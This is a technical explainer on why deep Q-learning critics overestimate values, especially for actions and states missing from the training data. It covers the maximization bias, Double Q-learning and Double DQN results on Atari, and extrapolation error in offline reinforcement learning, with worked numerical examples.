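# Overestimation in deep Q-learning on out-of-distribution inputs, and the part played by network architecture

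## Deep Q-learning, value estimates and unfamiliar inputs

Deep Q-learning is a form of reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent (a program that acts) learns from rewards instead of correct answers. A neural network predicts how much reward the agent will collect after each available action, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest predicted reward. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Mnih, Kavukcuoglu and colleagues (2013) trained such networks on seven Atari video games, using only the screen images and the score. The networks outperformed all earlier learning methods on six of the games.

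Deep Q-learning's value predictions are often too high, especially for situations and actions that the training data do not cover. Because the method computes its training labels partly from its own predictions, an error in one prediction can spread to others. How severe the problem becomes depends on the learning rule, the data and the network's architecture (the number and kind of its layers and the functions inside them).

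### The Q-learning update

At each time step the agent observes a state s, such as the joint angles of a robot or the last few frames of a game. It takes an action a, receives a reward r (a single number) and arrives in a next state s'. Together (s, a, r, s') make up one transition. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and a good policy earns a large return, which is the sum of future rewards with later rewards counting for less:

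R = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is usually 0.99 in Atari experiments. With that value, a reward of 1 at every step forever gives a discounted return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100. If no single reward exceeds 1, no return can exceed 100, so a prediction of 300 is too high whatever the agent does.

The Q-value Q(s, a) is the expected return after taking action a in state s and then following a given policy. An agent that knew the Q-values of the best possible policy would need no further planning, because it could pick the largest one in every state. Q-learning estimates these values from transitions. For each transition it computes a target

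y = r + γ max Q(s', a'),

where the maximum runs over all actions a' available in the next state, and then moves the old estimate a fraction α of the way towards it:

Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α[y − Q(s, a)].

Suppose the current estimate Q(s, a) is 4.0 and the agent receives a reward of 1. In the next state, s', the estimates for going left, staying and going right are 3.0, 4.5 and 5.0. With γ = 0.9, the target is 1 + 0.9 × 5.0 = 5.5. The old estimate is 1.5 below the target, so with α = 0.1 it rises to 4.15. If the episode had ended at s', the target would have been the reward alone.

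Only the 1 in this target comes from the environment. The other 4.5 is the learner's own discounted prediction, so researchers call y a bootstrapped target. The maximum in the formula also tends to select estimates that are too high, a bias that appears even with plentiful data.

Atari games and robots have far too many states for a table of Q-values, so a neural network with adjustable weights θ takes the table's place. The update becomes

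θ ← θ + α[y − Q(s, a; θ)] ∇Q(s, a; θ),

where the gradient ∇Q gives the direction in which to shift each weight so as to raise the prediction. The calculation treats y as a constant, although y depends on the weights too. As Mnih and colleagues point out, ordinary supervised learning fixes its labels before training begins. Here they move whenever the network does.

### Two kinds of critic

"Critic" usually means the value-estimating network in methods that pair it with a second network, but the term can also describe any network that estimates Q-values. Critics come in two designs, and the design affects what counts as an unfamiliar input.

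The deep Q-network (DQN) of Mnih and colleagues takes only the state as input and has a separate output for each action. The games they used had between 4 and 18 actions. One pass through the network gives the Q-value of every action in that state, so finding the maximum only requires comparing a few numbers.

This fails when actions are continuous, as with the torques on a robot's joints. Lillicrap, Hunt and colleagues (2015), in *Continuous control with deep reinforcement learning*, work out what happens if one chops the torques into steps instead: an arm with seven joints and only three settings per joint already has 3⁷ = 2,187 actions, and fine control needs many more settings. Searching the continuous range afresh at every step would be too slow. Their method, DDPG, belongs to the actor-critic family. The critic receives the state and the action together and returns one number. A second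 network, the actor, maps each state to an action μ(s), and training shifts its weights in whatever direction the critic's gradient indicates will raise Q(s, μ(s)). The target becomes

y = r + γ Q(s', μ(s')).

This formula contains no maximum, but the actor approximates one because it is trained to find actions to which the critic assigns high values. *Reward Machines* (2020) describes this training as moving the actor's output towards the critic's highest-valued action.

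Both designs usually also use a replay buffer and a target network. The replay buffer stores past transitions, often the latest million, and training draws small random batches from it to break up the strong correlation between consecutive steps. The target network is a delayed copy of the critic, used to compute y so that the labels do not shift at every update. Van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2016) refreshed the copy every 10,000 steps in the DQN experiments of *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, while Lillicrap and colleagues moved it a small fraction of the way toward the critic at each update. They needed delayed copies of both the actor and the critic to train without divergence, in which the estimates keep growing.

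The update-to-data ratio is the number of training updates for each new step of experience. *Deep Double Q-learning* (Nagarajan, White and Machado, 2025) gives it as 1/4 for DQN, or one update every four steps. *Dissecting Deep RL with High Update Ratios* (Hussing, Voelcker and colleagues, 2024) studies ratios of 8 and 32, which allow more learning from each transition but also repeat the bootstrapping many more times on the same data. Offline reinforcement learning is the limiting case, in which the learner gets a fixed dataset collected by some other policy and has no further contact with the environment. *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Levine, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) explains that any Q-learning program can run this way if one fills the buffer in advance and switches off data collection, though it won't necessarily learn well.

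### A small network, written out

The simplest critic is a fully connected network with one hidden layer. Its input is a list of numbers x, which holds the state in a DQN and the state joined to the action in an actor-critic method. Each hidden unit i multiplies the inputs by its own weights wᵢ, adds a constant bᵢ (the bias) and passes the sum through an activation function. The commonest is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, which leaves positive numbers alone and replaces negative ones with zero: ReLU(z) = max(0, z). The output layer then takes a weighted sum of the hidden units:

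Q(x) = c + v₁ ReLU(w₁·x + b₁) + … + vₘ ReLU(wₘ·x + bₘ).

Here w·x means multiplying matching entries and adding up. Take a single input x and two hidden units, with

Q(x) = 1 + 2 ReLU(x − 1) − ReLU(2 − x).

At x = 3 the first unit gives 2 and the second gives 0, so Q = 1 + 4 − 0 = 5. At x = 0 the first unit gives 0 and the second gives 2, so Q = −1. ReLU lets the graph of Q bend, here at x = 1 and x = 2, and the graph is straight everywhere else. Without an activation function, it would be a single straight line however many units the network had.

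In a DQN, all actions share the hidden units, but each action has its own output weights v and its own constant c (some versions share the constant too). Hussing and colleagues write a critic as Q(s, a) = φ(s, a)w, where φ stands for everything up to the last hidden layer and w for the output weights. This separates two possible causes of a large Q-value, large features φ and large weights w.

Critics used in practice are larger. The 2013 DQN had two convolutional layers, which scan the image for local patterns, followed by 256 ReLU units. The version that van Hasselt and colleagues tested had three convolutional layers, 512 ReLU units and a total of about 1.5 million weights. The last step was still a plain weighted sum, so it could produce a Q-value of any size. Designers can replace the ReLU, cap the output, or insert a step such as layer normalization (LayerNorm), which rescales the hidden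 values for each input.

### Measuring overestimation

A critic overestimates when its prediction exceeds the return that the agent can actually expect, which depends on the agent's policy. Nagarajan and colleagues compare Q(s, a) with the true expected return of the greedy policy, which always picks the action with the highest current estimate. By this definition, a critic may overestimate even if a better policy that the agent has not learned would have earned the predicted return.

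Nobody knows the true expected return in an Atari game, so researchers estimate it by sampling. Nagarajan and colleagues pause training every 250,000 steps and let the agent play for 125,000 steps, taking a random action about once in a thousand steps and the greedy action otherwise. For every state and action in the completed episodes, they record the critic's prediction and the discounted sum of the rewards that followed. They measure overestimation as the average prediction minus the average return.

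In a toy episode with γ = 0.9 and rewards 0, 0 and 1, the returns from the three steps are 0.81, 0.9 and 1, which average about 0.90. If the critic had predicted 1.2, 1.1 and 1.0, its average prediction would be 1.1, an overestimate of about 0.2. The return from a single episode may be low by chance, so the method averages over many episodes.

Two details can distort the comparison between predicted values and measured returns. DQN training usually clips rewards to between −1 and 1, so the measured returns must use clipped rewards too; comparing predictions with raw game scores would be meaningless. Some episodes also never finish. Nagarajan and colleagues stop play after 27,000 steps and replace the missing rewards with the critic's own prediction for the last state, so the measured returns partly depend on the estimates being tested. They argue that this has little effect because, for over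 98% of the steps in such an episode, discounting multiplies that prediction by less than 0.005.

With a similar comparison, van Hasselt and colleagues found that DQN overestimated in all 49 Atari games they tested, by widely varying amounts. Lillicrap and colleagues found that DDPG's estimates matched the returns of test episodes without systematic bias on simple control tasks. The estimates were worse on harder tasks, though the policies were often still good. The average gap between estimates and returns does not show whether the errors change the agent's behaviour. If every Q-value in a state is 10 too high, the ranking of the actions stays the same, so the agent makes the same choice.

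The gap is also hard to compare across tasks. An error of 5 is small where returns are around 100 and enormous where they are around 1. Delfosse, Schramowski and colleagues (2021), in *Adaptive Rational Activations to Boost Deep Reinforcement Learning*, therefore use a relative measure,

(Q − R) / R,

which they compute from 100 completed games per agent and plot on a logarithmic scale. For positive returns of a decent size this works well: a prediction of 60 against a return of 50 gives 0.2, as does 0.6 against 0.5.

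When R is close to zero, the ratio becomes very large. A prediction of 0.5 against a return of 0.01 gives a ratio of 49, though the error is only 0.49. Returns often shrink towards zero near the end of an episode, when few rewards remain. *Sigmoid-Weighted Linear Units for Neural Network Function Approximation in Reinforcement Learning*, a 2017 paper on activation functions, includes an example from Asterix and Asteroids in which the learned values followed the returns closely through most of a long game but were too high at the end, where the ratio magnifies errors most. Averaging Q and R separately before dividing reduces the problem, unless the average return is near zero.

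Negative returns are a worse problem because they reverse the sign of the ratio. If R = −10 and the critic predicts −5, it overestimates by 5, yet the ratio is −0.5, which looks like an underestimate. A prediction of −12 is an underestimate, but its ratio is +0.2. A logarithmic plot also cannot show negative values. Van Hasselt and colleagues report average DQN scores of −18.07 in Double Dunk, −2.47 in Tennis and exactly 0 in Montezuma's Revenge. These are raw scores, not discounted returns, but they suggest some caution about relative figures for such games, including Tennis, which Delfosse and colleagues report. Dividing by |R| instead of R corrects the sign, but the ratio still becomes very large when R is near zero. The difference Q − R avoids both problems and is worth reporting alongside any ratio.

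### Unseen actions and unseen states

All these measurements cover only the states and actions that the agent visits while it is being observed, but the critic also returns a value for any other input. An input is out-of-distribution (OOD) when the training data do not cover it. This can happen in two ways, which affect learning differently.

If a robot in a dataset always lifts a cup by its handle, gripping the rim is an unseen action in a known state, while a cup lying on its side is an unseen state. Levine and colleagues observe that in offline learning only the unseen action can disturb training. The states s and s' both come from the dataset, but the maximum or the actor supplies the action a' in the target. *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025) also traces the difficulty to Q(s', a'), which the learner must evaluate at state-action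 combinations absent from the data.

In the earlier worked update, suppose that the dataset contains no example of going right in state s', that going right is really worth 2.0, and that the other two estimates are correct. The target should then have been 1 + 0.9 × 4.5 = 5.05. It was 5.5 because the maximum was the 5.0 estimate for going right, so the target for (s, a) is 0.45 too high even though the dataset recorded that transition correctly. An agent that learns while acting would eventually go right, receive less than predicted and correct the estimate. An offline learner can't do this because it collects no new data.

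Whether an untried action makes the network's input unfamiliar depends on the architecture. In an actor-critic method, the action is part of the critic's input, so an untried action puts that input away from the training data, possibly far away. In a DQN, the input is just the state, which is familiar. The output for the untried action has never had a training target in that state, so its value comes from what the network learned about that action in other states.

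In purely offline training, no target depends on the value of an unseen state such as the cup lying on its side (leaving aside recordings that break off, whose final state appears only as an s'), so a very inaccurate estimate there does not spread. It matters once the robot is in use, knocks a cup over and has to choose an action from values that no data support. *Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning via Balanced Replay and Pessimistic Q-Ensemble* (2021), by contrast, deals with agents that train offline and then keep learning as they act. Such an agent reaches states the dataset never covered, more easily if a single policy collected the data, and its inaccurate value estimates for them then enter its training targets as well.

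## How taking the maximum turns random errors into inflated values

Suppose two actions are each worth exactly 10, and the estimate for each is independently 9 or 11 with equal probability. Each estimate averages 10, so neither is biased. But their maximum averages 10.5, because it is 9 only when both estimates are low, which happens one time in four, and 11 otherwise. A Q-learning target contains this maximum, so the target is too high on average.

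For any set of uncertain estimates, the expected maximum is likewise at least as large as the maximum of the expected values. In *Double Q-learning* (2010), van Hasselt related this effect to the "winner's curse" in auctions, where the winning bidder is often the one who overestimated the prize most. In his roulette example, an agent at each turn either places one of 170 one-dollar bets, nearly all of which lose 5.3 cents on average, or walks away with nothing. The agent stored its Q-values in a table rather than a neural network. After 100,000 updates of every action, Q-learning valued every bet at between $22.63 and $22.67. With a learning rate that shrank more slowly, the figure was about $9.60, still far too high for a losing bet. The values rose so high because each bet led back to the same state, so every target included the inflated maximum again.

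### The size of the bias

Thrun and Schwartz (1993), in *Issues in Using Function Approximation for Reinforcement Learning*, calculated the bias for a simple case. In the next state, n actions have the same true value, and the network that stores the values adds an error to each one. The errors are independent and uniform between −ε and ε, so every value in that range is equally likely.

To find the average of the largest error, first rescale each error Y to U = (Y + ε)/(2ε), which lies between 0 and 1. The largest of n such numbers is below u only if all of them are, and the probability of that is uⁿ. The probability density is the derivative, nuⁿ⁻¹, so the mean is

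∫₀¹ u · nuⁿ⁻¹ du = n/(n + 1).

Undoing the rescaling gives the average of the largest error:

c = 2ε · n/(n + 1) − ε = ε(n − 1)/(n + 1).

With three actions and ε = 1, the largest rescaled number averages 3/4, so c = 2 × 0.75 − 1 = 0.5. A single action produces no bias, and ten actions produce a bias of 0.82. The average stays below ε for any number of actions.

The target multiplies the maximum by γ, so one update inherits a bias of γc. The next update then builds on values that are already too high. Suppose that every state has three equally good actions and that all values are currently too high by e. After another round of updates they are too high by γ(e + c). Starting from correct values with γ = 0.99, the excess is 0.495 after one round, 0.985 after two and about 31 after a hundred. It stops growing at the fixed point, where e = γ(e + c), or

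e = γc/(1 − γ) = 0.495/0.01 = 49.5.

Errors that average zero and never exceed 1 have raised every value by almost 50.

A uniform rise would leave the agent's choices unchanged, but Thrun and Schwartz show that accumulated bias can ruin a policy when a task has an end. Suppose a robot earns 1 for reaching a goal and nothing before that. Correct values shrink by a factor γ with each step away from the goal, so the robot finds its way by moving towards higher values. With the bias, the value one step further back becomes γ(1 + c), which is 1.485 for γ = 0.99 and c = 0.5, so being further from the goal looks better than being next to it. This happens whenever γ is greater than 1/(1 + c), which is two thirds here.

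They also tested six function approximators on a simulated robot that had five actions and had to get around an obstacle. Even with the best approximator, learning failed completely at discount factors of 0.98 and above. Two of the six were networks with the same type of hidden unit but different output layers. One had a sigmoid output, an S-shaped function with fixed upper and lower limits, and did nearly as well as the best method. The other had a linear output and did only moderately well, for a narrow range of discount factors. Its values often exceeded their targets by 10 or more, although no return in the task could exceed 1.

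### When the formula applies

The formula ε(n − 1)/(n + 1) assumes that all the actions are equally good. If the best action is better than the others by more than 2ε, it always has the highest estimate and the average bias is zero. So c is an upper limit for errors of this kind. Thrun and Schwartz expected the bias to come close to c in navigation tasks, where many movements lead to places of similar value, and to stay well below it in board games, where a position usually has few good moves.

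The bias depends just as much on the errors being independent. If all three actions share a single error, their maximum has the same error, which averages zero. A network's outputs share weights, so their errors are rarely independent, as Thrun and Schwartz acknowledge in a footnote. The figure of 49.5 also requires errors of the same size in every state and at every update, whereas a real network reduces some of its errors as it trains. The figure is best read as an illustration of how much a small bias can accumulate at a high discount factor.

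*ADDQ* (Döring, Wille and colleagues, 2025) relaxes some of these assumptions. It considers a state with k actions, each tried N times, whose rewards are normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and proves that the bias is at least a constant times σ√(log k)/√N. More actions and noisier rewards raise this lower bound, and halving it takes four times as much data. In the paper's example, an agent first goes left or right and then picks one of several noisy actions. If the left side is slightly better but the right side has more actions or noisier ones, Q-learning can end up preferring the right because it overestimates that side more.

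Overestimates may also last longer than underestimates. The maximum is never below the estimate for the best action, so underestimating another action has no effect on it, while overestimating any action can raise it. Lee (2026), in *Sign-Separated Asymmetric Finite-Time Error Analysis of Q-Learning*, derives separate guarantees for how fast positive and negative errors shrink when the values are stored in a table, and the guaranteed rate can be slower for positive errors. These are worst-case guarantees, so the asymmetry need not appear in every run, though it did appear in Lee's constructed examples.

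### Inflated values without noise

Random errors are convenient for the mathematics, but the bias doesn't depend on them. Van Hasselt and colleagues prove a lower bound for a single state with m actions, where m is at least 2. It has three conditions: all the actions have the same true value V, the errors of the estimates add up to zero, and the average squared error C is greater than zero. Then

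max Q(s, a) ≥ V + √(C/(m − 1)).

For errors of +1, 0 and −1, C is 2/3 and the bound is 0.58, while the maximum is 1 too high. Errors of 0.58, 0.58 and −1.15 have the same C and meet the bound. Here two actions share the positive error equally and the third carries all the negative error, which gives the smallest possible overestimate for this C. The bound shrinks as m grows because more actions can share the positive error. With ordinary random errors, however, the bias increases with m.

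The curve-fitting demonstration by van Hasselt and colleagues contains no randomness. The state is a number between −6 and 6, and in any given state all ten actions have the same true value, which is sin(s) in one version and 2exp(−s²) in the others. For each action, they fitted a polynomial to the exact true values at 11 of the 13 whole numbers from −6 to 6. The first action lacked the samples at −5 and −4, the second those at −4 and −3, and so on up to the tenth, which lacked those at 4 and 5. Every action kept the samples at −6 and 6, so no curve had to extend beyond its data.

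The maximum of the ten curves was too high almost everywhere. With polynomials of degree 6, the average error was +0.61 for the sine and +0.47 for 2exp(−s²). With degree 9, the average error for 2exp(−s²) was +3.35, more than the true function's highest value.

The degree-9 curves were much closer to the samples. A degree-6 polynomial has seven coefficients, generally too few to pass through 11 points, and it visibly missed some of them. A degree-9 polynomial has ten, which allows a nearly exact fit. The function 2exp(−s²) is a narrow hump, with a height of 2 at s = 0, 0.74 at ±1 and nearly zero from ±2 outwards. To follow the hump and then stay flat, a polynomial needs large terms in high powers of s that almost cancel at the sampled states. Between samples, and especially in the gap where two are missing, these terms need not cancel, so the curve can swing far up or down. A degree-6 curve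 is not flexible enough to swing so far. Each action has its gap in a different place, so in most states at least one curve is too high, and the maximum selects it.

Thrun and Schwartz had linked overestimation to approximators that keep some error no matter how much data they are trained on. Here the more flexible approximator gave the worse result, even though its training labels were perfect. A deep network is also very flexible, although its errors between samples need not be shaped like a polynomial's.

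### Selecting with one estimate, evaluating with another

The maximum does two jobs: it selects an action and it supplies that action's value. One lucky error can therefore decide the choice and then inflate the result. Van Hasselt proposed to separate the two jobs. Double Q-learning keeps two tables, Q₁ and Q₂, and for each transition picks one of them at random to update. If the choice falls on Q₁, the algorithm finds the action a* with the highest value in Q₁(s', ·) and computes the target from the other table:

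y = r + γ Q₂(s', a*).

An update to Q₂ swaps the roles. Each table learns from its own share of the transitions, so the error in Q₂ does not depend on the error that led Q₁ to favour an action. In the opening example, where both actions are worth 10, the second estimate of the selected action is 9 or 11 equally often, so it averages the correct 10.

When the actions are not equally good, double estimation underestimates on average. If the second action is worth 9.5 instead, with errors of ±1 as before, ordinary maximization gives 10.375 on average, which is 0.375 too high. With double estimation, the first set of estimates wrongly prefers the second action one time in four, so the average is 0.75 × 10 + 0.25 × 9.5 = 9.875, which is 0.125 too low. Van Hasselt proved that, in expectation, the double estimate of the largest of a set of averages is never too high, and is exactly right when all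 the options have the same distribution.

The second part of that result depends on how the agent collects its samples. In *Revisiting Overestimation Bias Problem of Q-learning*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) gave an agent a single state with 20 to 80 actions, all with an average reward of zero. Q-learning's highest value was above zero and Double Q-learning's was below it, and both moved further from zero as the number of actions grew. By van Hasselt's lemma, the double estimate should be unbiased when all actions are equally good. Double Q-learning probably underestimated here because the agent chose its own samples. If an action's early rewards were unluckily low, the agent rarely tried it again, so its estimate stayed low. Li and colleagues shortlisted the K actions with the highest values in one table, then took the highest of the other table's values for those actions. With K = 1 this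 is Double Q-learning, and raising K moves the bias upwards.

### Double DQN on Atari games

Double DQN, which van Hasselt, Guez and Silver introduced, uses DQN's target network as the second estimate. It computes a target in three steps:

1. The current network, with weights θ, estimates the values of all actions in the next state s', and the algorithm notes the action a* with the highest one.
2. The target network, with its older weights θ⁻, supplies the value of a*.
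3. The target is y = r + γ Q(s', a*; θ⁻).

Suppose the current network gives the estimates from the earlier worked update (3.0 for left, 4.5 for stay and 5.0 for right, with a reward of 1 and γ = 0.9), and the target network gives 3.2, 4.6 and 4.1. DQN uses the target network's maximum and gets 1 + 0.9 × 4.6 = 5.14. Double DQN selects "right", which has the current network's highest estimate, but uses the target network's value for that action and gets 1 + 0.9 × 4.1 = 4.69. With the same two networks, Double DQN's target can never be higher than DQN's.

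The separation is only partial, because the target network is an earlier copy of the current one. Immediately after each refresh, the two are identical and Double DQN becomes ordinary Q-learning. Van Hasselt and colleagues therefore tripled the interval between refreshes in a tuned version.

"Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning" (2016) showed that DQN's widespread overestimation could hurt its performance on Atari games. In Asterix and Wizard of Wor, DQN's value estimates grew so large that they had to be plotted on a logarithmic scale, and its scores dropped when the growth began. Double DQN was much more stable in both games. The two methods used the same network and settings and differed only in the target, so the comparison is good evidence that overestimation caused the drop in scores. Overestimation was not always harmful, since DQN overestimated slightly in Pong and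 still played optimally.

On a scale where random play scores 0% and a human tester 100%, the median score over the 49 games rose from 93% with DQN to 115% with Double DQN. Asterix rose from 70% to 180% and Road Runner from 233% to 617%. Scores fell in some games, including Centipede, which dropped from 63% to 21%.

### Training two separate Q-functions

Double DQN trains one Q-function, whereas the original Double Q-learning algorithm trained two. Nagarajan, White and Machado (2025), in *Double Q-learning for Value-based Deep Reinforcement Learning, Revisited*, restored the second Q-function and tested the resulting algorithm, Deep Double Q-learning, on 57 Atari games with five runs per game. Each Q-function has its own target copy. The algorithm updates each Q-function by using its own target copy to select the action and the other's target copy to evaluate it. The two Q-functions learn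 from different random batches drawn from the same replay buffer. When it plays, the agent acts on the average of the two.

The tests covered three architectures. In the first, the two Q-functions share all the hidden layers but have separate output layers. In the second, they share the convolutional layers but have separate fully connected layers. In the third, they are separate networks. The version with shared hidden layers scored higher than Double DQN in 47 of the 57 games and overestimated less in 42. Aggregate scores were higher than Double DQN's by 31% with shared hidden layers, 32% with separate fully connected layers, and 23% with separate networks.

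The separate networks had by far the least overestimation and usually underestimated, yet they gained the least in score. In Seaquest, Double DQN's average score over its last three evaluations was about 6,400, against 19,600 with shared hidden layers and 9,700 with separate networks. In Venture, the scores were 629, 1,160 and 0, in the same order. So reducing the bias further did not reliably improve play. Nagarajan and colleagues suspect that the shared layers contribute to overestimation. They caution that these layers are also trained on both batches, which in effect doubles the batch size, so the comparison is not quite like for like.

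The update-to-data ratio also affected the scores. Deep Double Q-learning updates both Q-functions at once every eight steps, a ratio of 1/8, while Double DQN uses 1/4. In a test on 11 games, raising Deep Double Q-learning's ratio to 1/4 generally lowered its scores, although both the shared and the separate versions still overestimated less than Double DQN. Slower updating alone can't explain the gains, because when Nagarajan and colleagues ran Double DQN at 1/8 on all 57 games, it did about as well as before and still worse than Deep Double Q-learning.

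They also gave each Q-function its own replay buffer of half the size, so that no transition trained both. With shared layers, this reduced overestimation and left most scores about the same. Separate networks did badly with split buffers.

### Errors that both estimates share

Double estimation works to the extent that the second estimate doesn't share the first one's errors. In the curve-fitting demonstration, it reduced average errors of +0.61, +0.47 and +3.35 to within 0.02 of zero. Van Hasselt and colleagues made this possible by evaluating each action with the curve of another action five places along, whose missing samples lay in a different part of the range. If both curves had lacked the same two samples, they would have been the same polynomial, and the error of +3.35 would have remained.

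Two neural networks trained on one dataset may be closer to that second situation. In Deep Double Q-learning, they have the same architecture, start from the same random weights (a choice that helped in some games) and learn from the same buffer. The algorithm samples each transition about eight times. Training them on different batches makes some of their errors independent, but neither this nor splitting the buffer adds data on actions that nobody took.

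The offline dataset described earlier has no example of going right in state s', where going right is worth 2.0 and staying is worth 4.5. One network extrapolates upwards and predicts 5.0 for going right. If the second extrapolates similarly, it might predict 4.9. The first selects "right", the second evaluates it at 4.9, and the target is 1 + 0.9 × 4.9 = 5.41, where 5.05 would be correct. Taking the smaller of the two predictions, a common rule in actor-critic methods, also gives 5.41. Either way, 0.36 of the original 0.45 excess remains, and averaging over batches will not remove it because both networks are wrong in the same direction. In 1993, Thrun and Schwartz had suggested also training the network on made-up examples with low target values, so that its predictions would tend to be too low where real data are sparse.

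## What happens when targets use states and actions missing from the data

The bias from taking a maximum grows with the size of the errors, and a network's errors are usually largest where it has few examples to learn from. Fakoor, Mueller and colleagues (2021) apply this to offline learning in *Continuous Doubly Constrained Batch Reinforcement Learning*. They start with a favourable case, where the estimates are right on average for every action but vary much more for actions that the dataset rarely or never contains. Even then, the maximum tends to land on an unseen action, because an estimate that varies widely is more likely to be the highest.

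Suppose ten actions have the same true value and the errors in their estimates are independent and normally distributed. If the dataset covers all ten well, so that each estimate has a standard error of 0.1, the highest estimate is about 0.15 too high on average. If the dataset covers only one of them well, and the standard error for the other nine is 1, the highest estimate is about 1.49 too high on average, almost ten times as much. The covered action then has the highest estimate only about once in 400 times. Even one unseen action raises the bias from about 0.15 to about 0.48 when the other nine are well covered.

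Sharing errors between actions reduces the bias less here than it did when every action had the same error. If all nine unseen actions shared one error, the bias would still be about 0.40, because the maximum would select an unseen action when the shared error is positive and the well-covered action when it is negative.

With γ = 0.99, the earlier formula e = γc/(1 − γ) gives an accumulated excess of about 15 for a bias of 0.15 per update, and about 147 for a bias of 1.49. The formula assumes that errors stay constant in size, but Fakoor and colleagues argue that in offline learning they grow in a "vicious cycle". When an inflated target raises the Q-value of a recorded pair, the network's predictions for unseen actions can rise too, because no data correct them, and the next target is then even higher.

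### Extrapolation error

Fujimoto, Meger and Precup (2019) gave this problem its usual name, extrapolation error, in *Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration*. They define it as the error in value learning caused by a mismatch between the dataset and the state-action pairs the current policy would visit. It affects an update when the policy selects an action a' in the next state s' and the pair (s', a') is rare in the dataset or missing from it.

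"Off-Policy Deep Reinforcement Learning without Exploration" lists three causes of error in the estimated values of state-action pairs. The first is missing data. If a pair is absent, its estimate depends entirely on what the network learned from other pairs, and can be arbitrarily bad if none of them is similar. The second is model bias, which arises when outcomes are random and the sample is small. If an action leads to a state worth 10 half the time and to one worth 0 otherwise, it is worth 5 before discounting, but a dataset in which two of three attempts reached the better state puts it at 6.67. The third is that training weights pairs by how often they appear in the data, which may not match how often the policy being evaluated encounters them. If 990 of 1,000 transitions show a robot walking and 10 show it jumping, training mostly reduces the errors for walking, even if the policy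 jumps all the time.

For values stored in a table they define the error exactly, as

ε(s, a) = Q(s, a) − Q_B(s, a),

where Q is the policy's true value and Q_B is the value computed from the dataset B. An overestimate therefore has a negative ε. They prove that in an environment without randomness, the policy's values are free of this error for every possible reward function exactly when the policy only takes actions that the dataset records in the states it visits. One example of each is enough. With random outcomes, it may take infinitely many.

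*Frictional Q-Learning* (Kim and Lee, 2026) still uses this definition, and notes that theoretical upper bounds on the error for methods that keep a policy near its data grow with 1/(1 − γ)², which is 10,000 at γ = 0.99. These bounds describe the worst case, so they rule out little at high discount factors, and typical errors may be far smaller.

Fujimoto and colleagues give a toy problem in which a correct dataset can produce a bad policy. The problem has two states, s₀ and s₁, and two actions, a₀ and a₁. Taking a₁ in s₀ earns a reward of 1, and every other state-action pair earns 0. The dataset holds two transitions, both from the best policy: a₁ in s₀, which leads to s₁, and a₀ in s₁, which leads back to s₀.

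The learner in this example is a kernel method instead of a neural network. It values an action in any state by averaging the targets of recorded transitions that used the same action, giving more weight to nearby states. With only one example per action, the average has a single term, so each action gets the same value in both states:

Q(·, a₁) = 1 + γQ(s₁, a₀) and Q(·, a₀) = γQ(s₀, a₁).

The solution is 1/(1 − γ²) for a₁ and γ/(1 − γ²) for a₀. With γ = 0.9 these are 5.26 and 4.74, the correct values for the two recorded pairs. But the method also assigns 5.26 to a₁ in s₁, a pair missing from the data. The greedy policy therefore always takes a₁, although that action earns no reward in s₁.

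In this version the targets use only recorded next actions, so the error affects the agent's choice of action but not training. Suppose instead that the target takes the maximum over both actions, as Q-learning does. In s₁ the unseen a₁ has the higher value, so the first equation becomes Q(·, a₁) = 1 + γQ(·, a₁), which gives 1/(1 − γ) = 10. The value of a₀ rises to 9. The estimates for both recorded pairs are now nearly twice their true values, even though the data contain no noise. They stop at 10 because the kernel method can only average its targets. A neural network isn't limited to averaging, and Fujimoto and colleagues suggest that its estimates could grow without bound.

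### Learning without acting

They tested this with DDPG on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, using three kinds of data. In each test, an agent learned without collecting its own data, and they compared its value estimates with the returns from episodes that followed its current policy.

In the first test, a DDPG agent trained for a million steps, with strong random noise added to its actions to vary the data. A second, untrained agent then learned from the complete final replay buffer. Its value estimates were highly unstable, and it performed significantly worse than the first agent.

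In the concurrent test, two agents used the same algorithm and learned at the same time from one growing buffer, but only the first acted in the environment. The first agent's value estimates stayed stable while the second's diverged, and the second performed much worse in every trial. Fujimoto and colleagues conclude that a difference in initial policies is enough for extrapolation error to seriously harm performance.

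The imitation test used a million transitions from a fully trained expert agent to train a new one. The new agent soon began to take actions that the expert never took, its value estimates diverged rapidly, and it failed to learn. Expert data can be hard to learn from because the expert avoids bad actions and so leaves little evidence that they are bad.

Data from an unskilled policy can work better if they cover more states and actions. DDPG learned two tasks, swinging up a pendulum and reaching with a two-jointed arm, from just 5,000 steps of random actions. The tasks' state and action spaces were small enough for random behaviour to cover them.

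Double DQN doesn't solve the problem either. Gulcehre, Gómez Colmenarejo and colleagues (2021), in *Regularized Behavior Value Estimation*, trained it offline on Atari data and compared its predictions with the returns it got in play. It overestimated severely, and more so when trained on less of the dataset. Their measure squares each overestimate, so a few very large errors can dominate it. Overestimation fell drastically when the target used the next action recorded in the dataset instead of the one selected by the network. This supports the view that most of the overestimation came from unseen actions rather than from ordinary noise in the values of well-covered ones.

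*Posterior-Averaged Bellman Flow Matching for Distributional Critics* (2026) measures the critic's error at chosen distances from the data. It takes 128 held-out state-action pairs from a simulated puzzle task and moves each recorded action towards a random one in five equal steps. At each distance, the robot takes the altered action and then follows its policy, and the returns from 64 such episodes are compared with the critic's prediction. For a critic with no deliberate pessimism, the average positive overestimation was 0.38 of the dataset's return range, measured from the 5th to the 95th percentile. That critic already used layer normalization and a smooth alternative to ReLU, so the two together did not prevent overestimation on this task.

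Two critics trained in the same test generally disagreed more as the prediction error grew, with a rank correlation of 0.943. This correlation is weaker evidence than it appears because it is calculated from averages at only six distances.

An algorithm that searches for high Q-values can easily find them far from the data. *Test-Time Gradient Guidance of Flow Policies in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) compares several ways of adjusting an agent's actions to raise their Q-values. One method reached higher Q-values than sampling many actions and keeping the highest-rated one, but its actions were the farthest from the dataset and the agent performed poorly.

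### The tandem experiments

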